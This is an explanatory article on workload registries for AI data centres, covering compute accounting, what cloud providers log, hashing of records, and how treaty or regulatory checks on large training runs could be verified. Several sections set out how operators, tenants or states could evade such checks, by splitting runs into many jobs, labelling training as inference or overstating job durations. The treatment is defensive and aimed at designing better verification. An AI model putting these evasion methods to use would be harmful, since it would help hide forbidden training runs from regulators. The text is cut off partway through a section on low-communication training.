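# Workload registries in AI data centres: what they record, how they can be falsified, and what know-your-customer rules can add

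## What is a workload registry, and what is it meant to prove?

A workload registry is a record of the jobs, or workloads, that ran on a data centre's AI chips. The operator, meaning whoever is responsible for the chips, keeps the record, and each entry links one job to the chips that ran it and the hours they spent on it. Researchers have proposed such registries so that a regulator, or a foreign government that has signed an agreement on AI, can check that nobody used the chips to train a forbidden model. Proposals differ on how much an entry should hold, from a few high-level facts to enough information to repeat the whole job.

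The question has had a practical side since September 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought incident notification was a possible result but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

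### Chips, tenants and thresholds

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors that do very many multiplications and additions at once. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, in servers joined by fast networks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide and expect only a small fraction to contain AI chips.

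Some AI developers own their chips and are their own data centre operators. Others rent chips, usually from a cloud company. The cloud company is then the compute provider, and the developer is its tenant. The tenant chooses the software that runs on the chips but never touches the machines. A large technology firm may well be operator, provider and developer at once.

The chips spend most of their time on training and inference. In training, they adjust the millions or billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model performs well, and a large run can occupy thousands of chips for months. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. Scher and Thiergart point out that both consist of basic arithmetic, which makes them hard to tell apart at the level of the chip. An inspector can therefore count every chip in a building without learning what the chips are computing,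 which is the reason for keeping a registry.

Rules on AI training usually depend on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An international agreement could go further and forbid runs above some limit, which is the case Scher and Thiergart examine. They acknowledge that size is a stand-in for danger and will soon become a poor one, since better algorithms will get the same capabilities out of smaller runs. Much of the danger may also come from inference, or from work done on a model after its main training. A registry could therefore record every large training run accurately and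 still miss dangerous work.

### Jobs, chips and models

Writers on AI governance also propose registries of chips and of models, which are easy to confuse with workload registries. In a chip registry, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are, and the entry is updated with the new owner and location after a sale. Like vehicle registration, this records who has the item and where it is kept, but not how it has been used. A workload registry is meant to record what the chips are used for.

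A model registry lists finished models, perhaps with the compute that went into them and the results of safety tests. Its weakness is that if a developer never mentions a model, the registry looks the same as it would if the model did not exist. In a registry of chip use, anyone who knows that a chip exists can notice a day without an entry, because the chip has 24 hours to account for every day.

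That last condition is where the workload registry leans on the chip registry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the dependence explicit. In their scheme, organisations declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and, separately, what they use them for. A verifier (the regulator, foreign government or international body that does the checking) then has four things to establish:

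- the declared jobs ran as declared;
- those jobs kept the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- no large clusters exist outside the declarations.

Workload entries are claims about what ran. Verifiers need to test the model, the data and the code to check whether a job followed the rules, and they need chip tracking, inspections and intelligence work to find hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues add that a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four parts the verifier checks least well.

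The two kinds of declaration also differ in how much they reveal. A list of clusters shows a rival where the chips are, while a full record of use may contain model weights and training methods, which are the most valuable things an AI company has. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so a list of data centres may be acceptable too. For records of use, they want technology that lets the verifier test an entry without reading it. Scher and Thiergart expect a detailed registry to stay encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust. Writing the entries is easier than verifying them, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that operators could start keeping such a registry within a year.

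### Who might falsify an entry

How far anyone should believe an entry depends on who had a reason to lie and what that party controlled at the time.

A tenant can deceive its provider. Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips, tells the provider that it is serving a chatbot, and trains a model instead. The provider then enters "inference" in good faith, but the entry is false. The tenant controls the software but not the building, the network switches, the power meters or the provider's billing system, so the provider has evidence that the tenant cannot edit.

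An operator can deceive its regulator because it writes the registry and owns the meters and logs behind it. The same is true of a developer that owns its chips, since no provider stands between it and the regulator. But the operator does not control everyone who could expose the deception. A regulator can obtain a legal right of entry, compare the registry with the records of chip suppliers and electricity companies, and listen to employees who are unwilling to take part in a fraud.

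A state that wants to deceive another state can order the operator to lie, have its own regulator certify the lie, and pressure anyone who might talk. Baker and colleagues treat protecting whistleblowers from their own government as a separate design problem. Scher and Thiergart consider the most capable state agencies, with physical access to the chips, billions of dollars for AI projects and potentially billions more for defeating the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder for such agencies, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Much weaker checks are enough for a cloud company that wants to catch a dishonest customer.

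Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security for the two sides of a check, and one organisation can be both. A compute provider verifies its tenants' conduct and must prove its own to the regulator. The regulator's government may in turn have to prove the country's conduct to other governments. Evidence becomes less convincing at each step. The provider can trust a power reading because it installed the meter, but the regulator can trust that reading only if it trusts the provider, and a foreign government only if it trusts both the provider and the regulator. So a mechanism that works well for checking tenants may add nothing between rival states, even if it is well engineered.

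The distinction also matters after somebody finds a violation, because it may be unclear whether the tenant or the provider is to blame, or whether a company acted alone or with its government's support. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to settle this. A provider or host government should notice a violation on its own premises before any foreign verifier does, so failing to report it could indicate complicity. This seems right for a provider that had the means to find out, but a provider deceived by its tenant would also report nothing, and an outsider could not tell it from a complicit one.

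### Compute accounting

A list of permitted jobs does not prove that no forbidden job ran. In compute accounting, the operator supplies that proof by showing that its chips were so busy with verified work that too little time remained for anything forbidden. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track.

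The method has four steps.

1. Count the chips at the site.
2. Multiply by the length of the period. This gives the available chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour.
3. Subtract the chip-hours whose use the verifier has confirmed, for example by partial re-running, in which it repeats small pieces of a declared job to see whether the results match.
4. Compare what is left with the chip-hours that a forbidden run would need.

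The comparison requires a way to turn chips and time into FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak rate that a chip attains in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one chip-hour yields about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

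A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 100,000 × 24 × 90, or 216 million, chip-hours available in a 90-day accounting period. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸), or about 69 million chip-hours, which is 32% of the total. If the verifier has confirmed the use of 70% of the chip-hours, the remaining 30% come to about 65 million. That is slightly too few for the run, so the operator has shown that no run of 10²⁶ FLOP took place in the unexplained time.

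With a limit of 10²⁵, a forbidden run needs only 6.9 million chip-hours, so the same site must keep its unexplained share under about 3%.

| Limit on one training run | Chip-hours needed | Largest unexplained share, one site | Largest unexplained share, ten such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 3.2% | 0.32% |

The last column reflects the fact that a run can be spread across several buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let data centres in different places act as one. If each of ten sites could leave 31% of its time unexplained, every site would pass its own check, but together they would have about 670 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a run more than nine times the limit of 10²⁶. The ten sites must therefore share a single allowance of 69 million chip-hours.

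Which sites have to share an account depends on who might be lying. If ten rival companies each own one site, a domestic regulator can reasonably keep ten separate accounts, unless a single tenant rents chips from several of them, because then no provider sees the tenant's total use. A foreign government that suspects the state itself has to treat every site in the country as part of one account, because the state could use them all for one run.

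Small sites matter for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart would like to exempt low-capacity data centres from verification, but they worry that distributed training will rule this out. The arithmetic supports their concern. A site with 5,000 chips of the kind in the example has 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days, which is more than a run of 10²⁵ requires, and seven such sites could together complete a run of 10²⁶.

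Unexplained chip-hours need to be added up across accounting periods as well as across sites. A limit on the size of a run sets no deadline for finishing it, so a developer could spread the run over several periods. Over four periods of 90 days, the single site in the example has 864 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ needs 8% of them. A verifier who checks each quarter separately and allows 32% of its chip-hours to go unexplained would miss a run spread out in this way.

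### Why the sum is less simple than it looks

The worked example assumed 40% utilisation throughout. Real utilisation varies with the model, the software and the skill of the engineers, and an error in the figure can cause problems for the verifier in two places.

The amount of unexplained time a registry can allow depends on how efficiently an operator could use the chips during it. If engineers could reach 60% of the chips' peak 16-bit rate, each chip-hour would yield 2.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fit into 46 million chip-hours, or 21% of the site's total. Lower-precision arithmetic could reduce that share further, since an H100's peak 8-bit rate is about twice its 16-bit rate. It is safest to assume the best performance a determined cheat could get, but this makes the allowance smaller and increases the burden on honest operators.

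An operator can also overstate how long a verified job took. Suppose it declares 10²⁶ FLOP of inference work and enters 93 million chip-hours for it, implying 30% utilisation. If the chips ran at 40%, they finished after 69 million chip-hours. The other 23 million are free for another use and would yield about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Repeating pieces of the job would confirm that it took place, but would not on its own show that it took as long as the operator claimed. For that, the verifier needs to know how fast a given job could have run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems.

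Chips also perform some training operations more than once. A training step passes data forward through the layers of the model, then works backwards to find how each weight should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips compute them again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference may be innocent, but a verifier who relies on totals alone cannot tell whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations were repeats or part of another job. Two gaps of that size add up to a complete run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for duplicated operations.

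The problems above all arise when an operator makes an affirmative claim, that its chips were doing a particular job and that the job filled their time. Scher and Thiergart suggest a partial solution, which is that the operator can sometimes make a negative claim instead, such as that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run. If the network connections of a group of chips are too slow for such a run, the verifier can subtract all their hours, regardless of how efficiently the chips worked or how completely the operator described their jobs. However, this approach restricts what the chips can do, which may also get in the way of permitted work.

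Measurement error also makes compute accounting less reliable as the limit tightens. If the verifier's figure for confirmed use at the example site is wrong by 5% of the total, the error is 10.8 million chip-hours. That is tolerable under a limit of 10²⁶, but under a limit of 10²⁵ it is larger than the violation the verifier is looking for. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because it may be hard to tell a small violation from noise with methods built on sampling and approximation.

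Undeclared chips appear in neither the count at the start of the calculation nor the remainder at the end, so even a flawless account of the declared sites has no bearing on them. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, no one had tracked them centrally. Hidden chips can also be combined with unexplained time at declared sites. Suppose the example site leaves 20% of its hours unexplained, which is worth 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 15,000 undeclared chips elsewhere contribute 4.7 × 10²⁵ over the same 90 days. Each amount is well under a limit of 10²⁶, but the sum is over it. Baker and colleagues propose holding the declared sites and the search for hidden clusters each to half the limit, so that two violations too small to detect cannot add up to one over the limit. The declared site would then fail its check, because its unexplained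 time exceeds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This buffer still depends on the search, however. If the search misses the 15,000 chips altogether, they can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on their own in a little over six months.

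## What does a registry entry record?

If a registry entry holds only a label and a number of chip-hours, a verifier doing compute accounting has to trust the label before subtracting the hours. A fuller entry contains details the verifier can test, but a thief could steal them. Most of the argument about what operators should record comes from this trade-off.

### The low-detail registry

Scher and Thiergart call the least demanding version a low-detail registry. For each AI workload, the operator records whether it was training or inference, which model and project it belonged to, and how large it was. Ideally, the entries account for every use of every chip in the data centre. They contain no code, data or weights, so a rival who stole the registry would learn that a company was training a new model, and roughly how big the effort was, but could not copy the model.

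Scher and Thiergart do not think such a registry gives strong guarantees, because nobody repeats any of the work to check that it happened. A verifier can compare the entries with high-level readings from the chips, such as power draw. But the operator also influences those readings, and Scher and Thiergart think a dishonest operator could probably fake both together. An operator could also record a single workload as several. Their stronger alternative is a registry of training transcripts, which are complete enough to repeat a run but far more sensitive.

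A weak guarantee still has some use. An operator that enters a forbidden run as inference has told a specific, dated lie. That lie could be very useful to a domestic prosecutor, because it has to stay consistent with the bills, the meter readings and what the staff remember.

### What compute providers already hold

Providers keep a lot of information for their own purposes, such as billing, maintenance and catching fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of it a regulator could use. The paper draws on interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of several providers, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and the smaller CoreWeave.

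Every provider has its customers' names, addresses, payment data and login IP addresses. These show who is paying, or who claims to be. Customers can fake much of this information unless the law requires the provider to check it.

Billing records are much harder to fake. They show which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long, and a tenant who wants 20,000 chips has to order that many. Heim and colleagues rate this information as highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The provider can use it, with an assumed utilisation, to calculate total FLOP, which Heim and colleagues call theoretical compute.

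A bill records how long a tenant had access to machines, but not how much it used them. Tenants reserve machines for days or months at a time and pay the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The bill also doesn't show whether the tenant ran one large training run, several small ones or a chatbot. But if the provider assumes the best achievable utilisation, it can use the bill to calculate the most computation the tenant could have done. If that maximum is below a legal limit, the tenant cannot have broken the limit with this provider.

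For each cluster, or group of linked servers, providers monitor power draw and the traffic between machines. From this, providers can tell whether the chips were working and which ones were exchanging data, and so could have been working on the same job. Servers with no network path between them could not have been sharing a job. Power draw is a rougher guide to the amount of work done, because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, though calibrating for a particular device improves the estimate. A customer can also mislead the provider by changing how its job behaves, though this usually makes the job less efficient.

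Readings from the chips come closer to measuring the work. They include how busy the processing cores are and how fast data moves in and out of memory. Some chips also count the operations they perform. Even these counts give only an upper bound for any one job, since some of the operations may be unrelated to it. Heim and colleagues describe such detailed monitoring of an individual customer as unusual.

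Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning they get the whole machine and run all the software on it themselves. The provider still controls the network but can't easily collect readings from the chips. The largest training jobs generally run on machines with a single tenant, who may well prefer bare metal. So a registry could lack chip-level data for the jobs it exists to record.

Providers could answer most questions about a workload by inspecting the customer's code and data, but they normally do not. Their contracts allow it only with the customer's permission, to keep the service running, or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues conclude that without such direct access, a provider cannot currently verify which model a customer ran or on what data.

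A provider's own data covers the four facts in a low-detail registry unevenly. The provider can fill in the size, at least as an upper bound, and make an informed guess at whether the job was training or inference. It has to ask the customer about the model and the project.

It is less clear what the large providers log in 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates provider metadata and billing records as "currently deployable", the top of a four-point scale, but bases this rating largely on the work of Heim and colleagues rather than on a new examination of providers' systems. Ansari also notes that each provider's data covers only its own customers and excludes companies that run their own chips. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no major provider that published exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices use. A regulator drafting a registry rule would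 have to start by asking each provider what it records.

### A sample entry

Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days at the 100,000-chip site from the earlier examples and tells the provider it is using them to serve a chatbot. The company, provider and figures are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Example Chat Ltd | Customer's documents |
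| Chips | 20,000 H100s, bare metal | Provider's allocation records |
| Period | 1–30 June, 720 hours | Provider's billing system |
| Chip-hours rented | 14.4 million | Provider's billing system |
| Chip-hours idle | 0.6 million | Provider's power meters |
| Average power | 21 MW | Provider's power meters |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy within small groups, light between them | Provider's network switches |
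| Traffic leaving the site | 40 terabytes | Provider's network meters |
| Chip utilisation | No reading | Not available on bare metal |
| Operations | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider's estimate, assuming 40% utilisation |
| Restarts | 9 | Customer's word |
| Type | Inference | Customer's word |
| Model | Chat model, version 3 | Customer's word |
| Project | Public chatbot | Customer's word |
| Related entries | None | Customer's word |

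The estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice what a limit of 10²⁵ would allow for a training run, so the job is legal only if it was inference. The provider's evidence that it was inference is the customer's word and a pattern of network traffic that suggests it.

Comparing the fields with one another can expose a careless lie. A chatbot usually sends its answers out of the building one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the packaging around each token at about 200 bytes. At that size, 40 terabytes is enough for at most 200 billion tokens, so the chips performed about 10¹⁴ operations for every token they sent. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce a token, so this chatbot would appear to have 50 trillion weights, which is improbably large.

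There may be an innocent explanation. The users may have submitted very long documents, which take computation to process but produce little output, or the model may have written long chains of reasoning that users never saw. Still, the provider now has a good reason to ask the customer, without having seen any of the customer's code.

### What counts as one job

The sample has one entry for one rental, but a registry could divide the work differently. Heim and colleagues define a workload as a computational task set by a specific piece of software and run on a given arrangement of hardware. Under a strict reading, a new workload starts whenever an engineer edits the code or adds a server, and both may happen during a long training run. A registry could instead treat every job that updates the same set of weights as part of one run. That would suit a limit on training better, but the provider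 cannot see the weights and would again depend on the customer for this information.

It seems best to record both the blocks of chips and the runs that use them. The provider can open an entry for each block it hands over, which it can observe for itself. The customer can use the field for related entries, shown in the sample, to state which entries belong to the same run. A customer who wants to hide a large run will leave this field empty.

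Restarts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. When a chip fails during a large run, the engineers usually restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and lose any work done since. Separate entries for each launch could fill pages for a single run, while one shared entry would hide the lost work in the total. Suppose the sample job was actually a training run, and each of its nine restarts wiped out two hours of work. That comes to 360,000 chip-hours, or 2.5% of the rental. The lost work left no trace in the finished model, so a verifier could not confirm it by repeating pieces of the surviving run. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 3.2% of the whole site's time could go unexplained, so losses at this rate across the site would use up most of the allowance. It makes sense to record lost hours separately, with the time of each failure.

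Idle hours need entries too, because otherwise nobody can tell an idle chip from a missing record. Idle entries are among the easier ones to check, since a server draws considerably more power when working than when idle. Chips that run at low load for long periods are harder to classify, so the registry's rules would have to set a power level below which a chip counts as idle.

An entry also needs a unit for the size of a job. Chip-hours come straight from the bill, but they are a poor measure of how much work the chips did. Counting the operations the chips performed is better, though it includes any repeated work. A third option is to count only the operations the model needed, but Scher and Thiergart point out that this requires knowing how many tokens it processed, which is information the customer usually holds. An entry could take the first two figures from the provider and the third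 from the customer, and a large gap between them would need explaining.

### How small is too small to enter?

Heim and colleagues would have providers look only at the largest jobs and ignore the vast majority of workloads. This keeps costs down and spares small customers from surveillance, but it conflicts with compute accounting, which needs the hours from all jobs to add up to the total.

Suppose a registry exempts any job under 10,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP in the running example. About 6,900 jobs just under this limit would use as many chip-hours as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A workable compromise is to combine each customer's small jobs into one daily entry that records their total chip-hours. This keeps the registry short while still counting every chip-hour, and the provider can see if a customer's total starts to grow.

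Exempting whole sites is riskier. The 2023 US executive order required owners to report clusters that had fast enough networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. The owner of a site half that size would not have had to report it, but the site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days at 40% utilisation.

### Fixing the record before an audit

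Heim and colleagues suggest that providers give regulators high-level figures on request and keep the detailed records confidential unless an enforcement case or a court requires them. This protects customers, but it leaves the records with providers, who might want to rewrite them when an audit is announced.

A cryptographic hash removes that opportunity. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. The operator can close its registry every night, compute the hash and send the regulator only the string. Months later, the regulator can ask for a particular night's record, hash it and compare the result with the string it received.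 If they match, the record is the one the operator committed to that night.

Low-detail entries are so short that a regulator could guess their contents by hashing "training" and "inference" with every plausible size until a hash matched the operator's. The operator prevents this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing the number only at the audit. It should also hash each entry separately, so that it can reveal one without showing the rest.

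None of this makes an entry true. If the operator writes "inference" for a training run, the hash shows only that the entry hasn't changed since it was hashed. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose hashing evidence that the operator did not write, namely the data that enters and leaves the data centre. A device on the cables to the outside world would hash this traffic as it passes. The verifier receives the hashes and records the time, while the operator stores the original traffic. A splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see everything sent to the verifier and confirm that it contains only hashes. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching traffic to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared jobs would have produced it.

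The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop a hidden job's results from leaving unnoticed through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the job from running. It relies on physical monitoring of the building to rule out other routes.

The verifier does not need to open everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks will hit at least one false record with probability

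1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which would catch misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however many records there are. In a workload registry, randomly sampling chip-hours works better than randomly sampling entries, because a sample of entries could easily miss one enormous false entry among thousands of small true ones. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up 3.2% of the example site's 90-day total, so a random sample of 100 chip-hours would include at least one from that run with a probability of about 96%. But sampling helps only if the verifier can recognise a false chip-hour, and a low-detail entry does not contain enough information for that.

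The agreement determines how long the operator must keep the originals, but that period should be longer than the longest run anyone would plausibly attempt, not just one accounting period. Registry entries take up almost no space, but stored traffic takes up much more. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, each with 200 bytes of packaging, generates about 17 terabytes a day from the packaging alone, or 1.6 petabytes in 90 days, before compression.

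An operator might also lose a file deliberately to hide what it ran, since a hash can't show what ran without the original. Baker and colleagues observe that states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal a violation in itself. A registry would need a similar rule for missing originals.

### When inference is part of training

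Even an honest customer may now have trouble deciding whether to label a workload "training" or "inference".

The main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference and doesn't change the weights. It can take up much of the computing time, particularly if each answer involves pages of reasoning. Developers can run this work on separate chips, which periodically receive fresh copies of the weights and send back text. An operator who looked only at those chips would be correct to record their workload as "inference".

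Synthetic data causes a similar difficulty. A developer may have one model generate text or computer code, keep the best output, and train another model on it. The generation may finish months before the training begins, and the two may run at different providers.

Heim and colleagues use finer labels for the stages of a model's life: design, training, enhancement and deployment. They put reinforcement learning under enhancement, which they describe as refining a trained model with a smaller data set. That description covers the size of the data set but not the amount of compute. The scheme also has no obvious place for a finished model that generates training material for its successor.

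Developers seldom publish how they divide their compute between these activities, so the figures in this example are assumed. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model's initial training and the same amount on reinforcement learning, and three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute goes into generating answers. A registry that labels work only as training or inference would record 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference. The developer would appear to be well within a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, although making the model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

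The proportions change if the registry counts chip-hours instead of operations. Scher and Thiergart note that memory speed tends to limit chips when they generate text, so the chips perform fewer operations per hour. If utilisation is 10% for writing the answers and 40% for everything else, the writing takes 125 million chip-hours and the rest takes 52 million. The label "inference" would then cover 38% of the operations but 71% of the chip-hours.

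The people who draft a rule must decide whether generating synthetic data counts towards its limit. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests that it should, because it includes synthetic data generation in the computation used for training. To support a rule that counts it, a registry has to show where a job's output went as well as what the chips were doing.

Instead of the single label, it would be better to record whether the job changed any weights and whether its output went to users or to a later training job. Providers cannot reliably determine either at present. Heim and colleagues list changes to weights in memory as something providers cannot yet observe, although they think customers would find such changes hard to disguise. Network meters show how much data left the building, but not whether a person read it or a developer stored it for training.

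The answer to the second question can also change after the job has ended. A company may run a chatbot in June, correctly enter it as inference, and decide in October to train a new model on the saved conversations. The registry can record this connection if the October entry must name the earlier jobs whose output it used, but the customer would supply that list, as with the field for related entries in the sample.

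## How can one training run be recorded as many jobs?

A training run can stop and resume without losing anything, because its whole state can be saved in a checkpoint. The checkpoint holds the model's weights, a few running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, and the run's place in the training data. The same chips or different ones can load it and carry on an hour or a year later. Several groups of chips can also work on one run simultaneously if they keep exchanging their changes to the weights. Training therefore has no fixed point where one job ends and the next begins.

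Honest developers routinely divide their training runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion weights, which independent participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens in return for rewards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run came to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At least 70 participants supplied chips, joining and leaving as they liked. If every participant's data centre had kept a workload registry, the run would have appeared under 70 or more names, with an average share of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the size of the largest jobs that an exemption at 10,000 chip-hours would let through. No single registry would have shown how big the run was, even though nobody hid anything.

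Researchers call deliberately recording one training run as many jobs "workload splitting" or "compute structuring". Heim and colleagues take the second name from finance, where money launderers "structure" a large sum by dividing it into payments too small to attract attention.

### Sequence, parallel and other names

The simplest way to split a training run is into consecutive jobs. The operator saves a checkpoint, closes the job's registry entry, and opens a new entry for a job that resumes training from the saved weights.

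In a parallel split, several groups of chips train the same model at once, and each group has its own entry. The groups may belong to different accounts, providers or clusters. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists all three as ways for a customer to break up a workload.

A developer can also record part of the run as something the rule does not count, such as inference or scientific computing. The provider needs measurements to expose a false label, and these measurements matter for the other kinds of split too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the method Seferis and Fist proposed in 2025 for catching split runs works only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips.

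But the label may also be true, as when separate chips generate the answers for reinforcement learning. Those chips can be far from the ones that adjust the weights, and can even use a copy of the model a few updates out of date. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-2, for which the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for a model with 32 billion weights. These machines used four times as much compute as those doing the training, so even if every machine's work had been labelled correctly, only a fifth of the run's compute would have appeared as training.

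### A hundred jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a rule forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a developer enters such a run as 100 jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. With H100s at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples, each job takes about 694,000 chip-hours. With 20,000 chips, the developer finishes one job in 35 hours and all 100 in 145 days. The chips, the hours and the label "training" are accurate in every entry. If the rule applies to each job separately, the developer has complied, and would still comply if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP.

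Compute accounting alone does not solve this, because splitting the run into jobs leaves no unexplained hours. The developer runs each job as declared but does not disclose that it started from the weights the previous job had saved. A verifier who repeats pieces of a job gets matching results and subtracts its hours as permitted training, so the forbidden run is hidden among the confirmed hours, where nobody is looking for it.

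The rule therefore has to add jobs together, and the people drafting it must choose which ones.

Adding up each customer's jobs gives 10²⁶ FLOP and exposes the run. But if ten customers enter ten jobs each, every customer's total is only 10²⁵. The sum also flags a laboratory that ran 100 unrelated experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP and never made a large model. Quarterly totals would miss the run even for a single customer, because only about 62 of the 35-hour jobs fit into 90 days. The totals would be 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first quarter and 3.8 × 10²⁵ in the next, both under the limit.

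Adding up jobs by model best fits the purpose of the limit. The rule could count the operations that went into a job's starting weights as well as those the job performed. The second job would then start at 10²⁴ FLOP and the hundredth at 9.9 × 10²⁵, and the total would reach 10²⁶ however the developer divided the run. The laboratory's 100 experiments would still be counted separately. But the provider cannot see the weights, and a customer can give 100 jobs 100 different model names. The drafters would also have to decide how to treat weights trained by someone else, because a company that spent 10²³ FLOP adapting another developer's very large model would be over the limit as soon as it started.

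Totalling the computation at each site doesn't require trusting anyone's claims about customers or models. But the example site with 100,000 chips performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP every 29 days through legitimate work alone. A 10²⁶ FLOP run spread evenly over ten such sites would add only 10²⁵ FLOP to each site's total.

| Jobs the rule adds together | One customer, one site | Ten customers, one site | One customer, ten sites | Honest work that also goes over |
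|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under the limit | Under | Under | None |
| Same customer | Over | Under | Over, if the sites pool their records | A laboratory with many separate experiments |
| Same model | Over, if the customer names the model truthfully | Over, if all ten do | Over, if the name is true and the sites pool their records | Small changes to a very large model |
| Same site | Over | Over | Under | Any large, busy site |

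An operator can calculate all three totals from the same entries. It seems sensible to treat any total over the limit as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation.

### What a split costs

Recording the run as 100 consecutive jobs on the same chips changes hardly anything except the paperwork. It requires 99 stops, but developers of large models save checkpoints regularly anyway. Assuming each stop wastes ten minutes, the stops add up to 16.5 hours, or 0.5% of the 145 days. Moving to another data centre between jobs adds a little more delay, because the checkpoint has to be transferred. A model with 500 billion weights and three 32-bit numbers to save for each one has a checkpoint of about 6 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in eight minutes.

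Sequential splitting does not reduce the size of the cluster, however. The same run would take 19 months on 5,000 chips instead of 20,000. A developer who wants to avoid large clusters and still finish within a few months has to split the work in parallel, which requires the groups of chips to communicate.

In ordinary data-parallel training, every group holds a full copy of the model, and each step goes as follows:

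1. Each group takes a different share of a batch of training data.
2. It calculates how every weight should change to fit that share better. These changes are the gradient.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average, so the copies stay identical.

At every step, the chips exchange one number for every weight in the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second. The networks inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but a household internet connection is not. Epoch AI calculates that with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days. The whole run needs some 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

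### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method for training a model across several sites. All the sites start from the same weights. Each trains alone for a set number of steps, often written H, then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, use the result to update the shared weights, and begin the next round. They communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges, cutting traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

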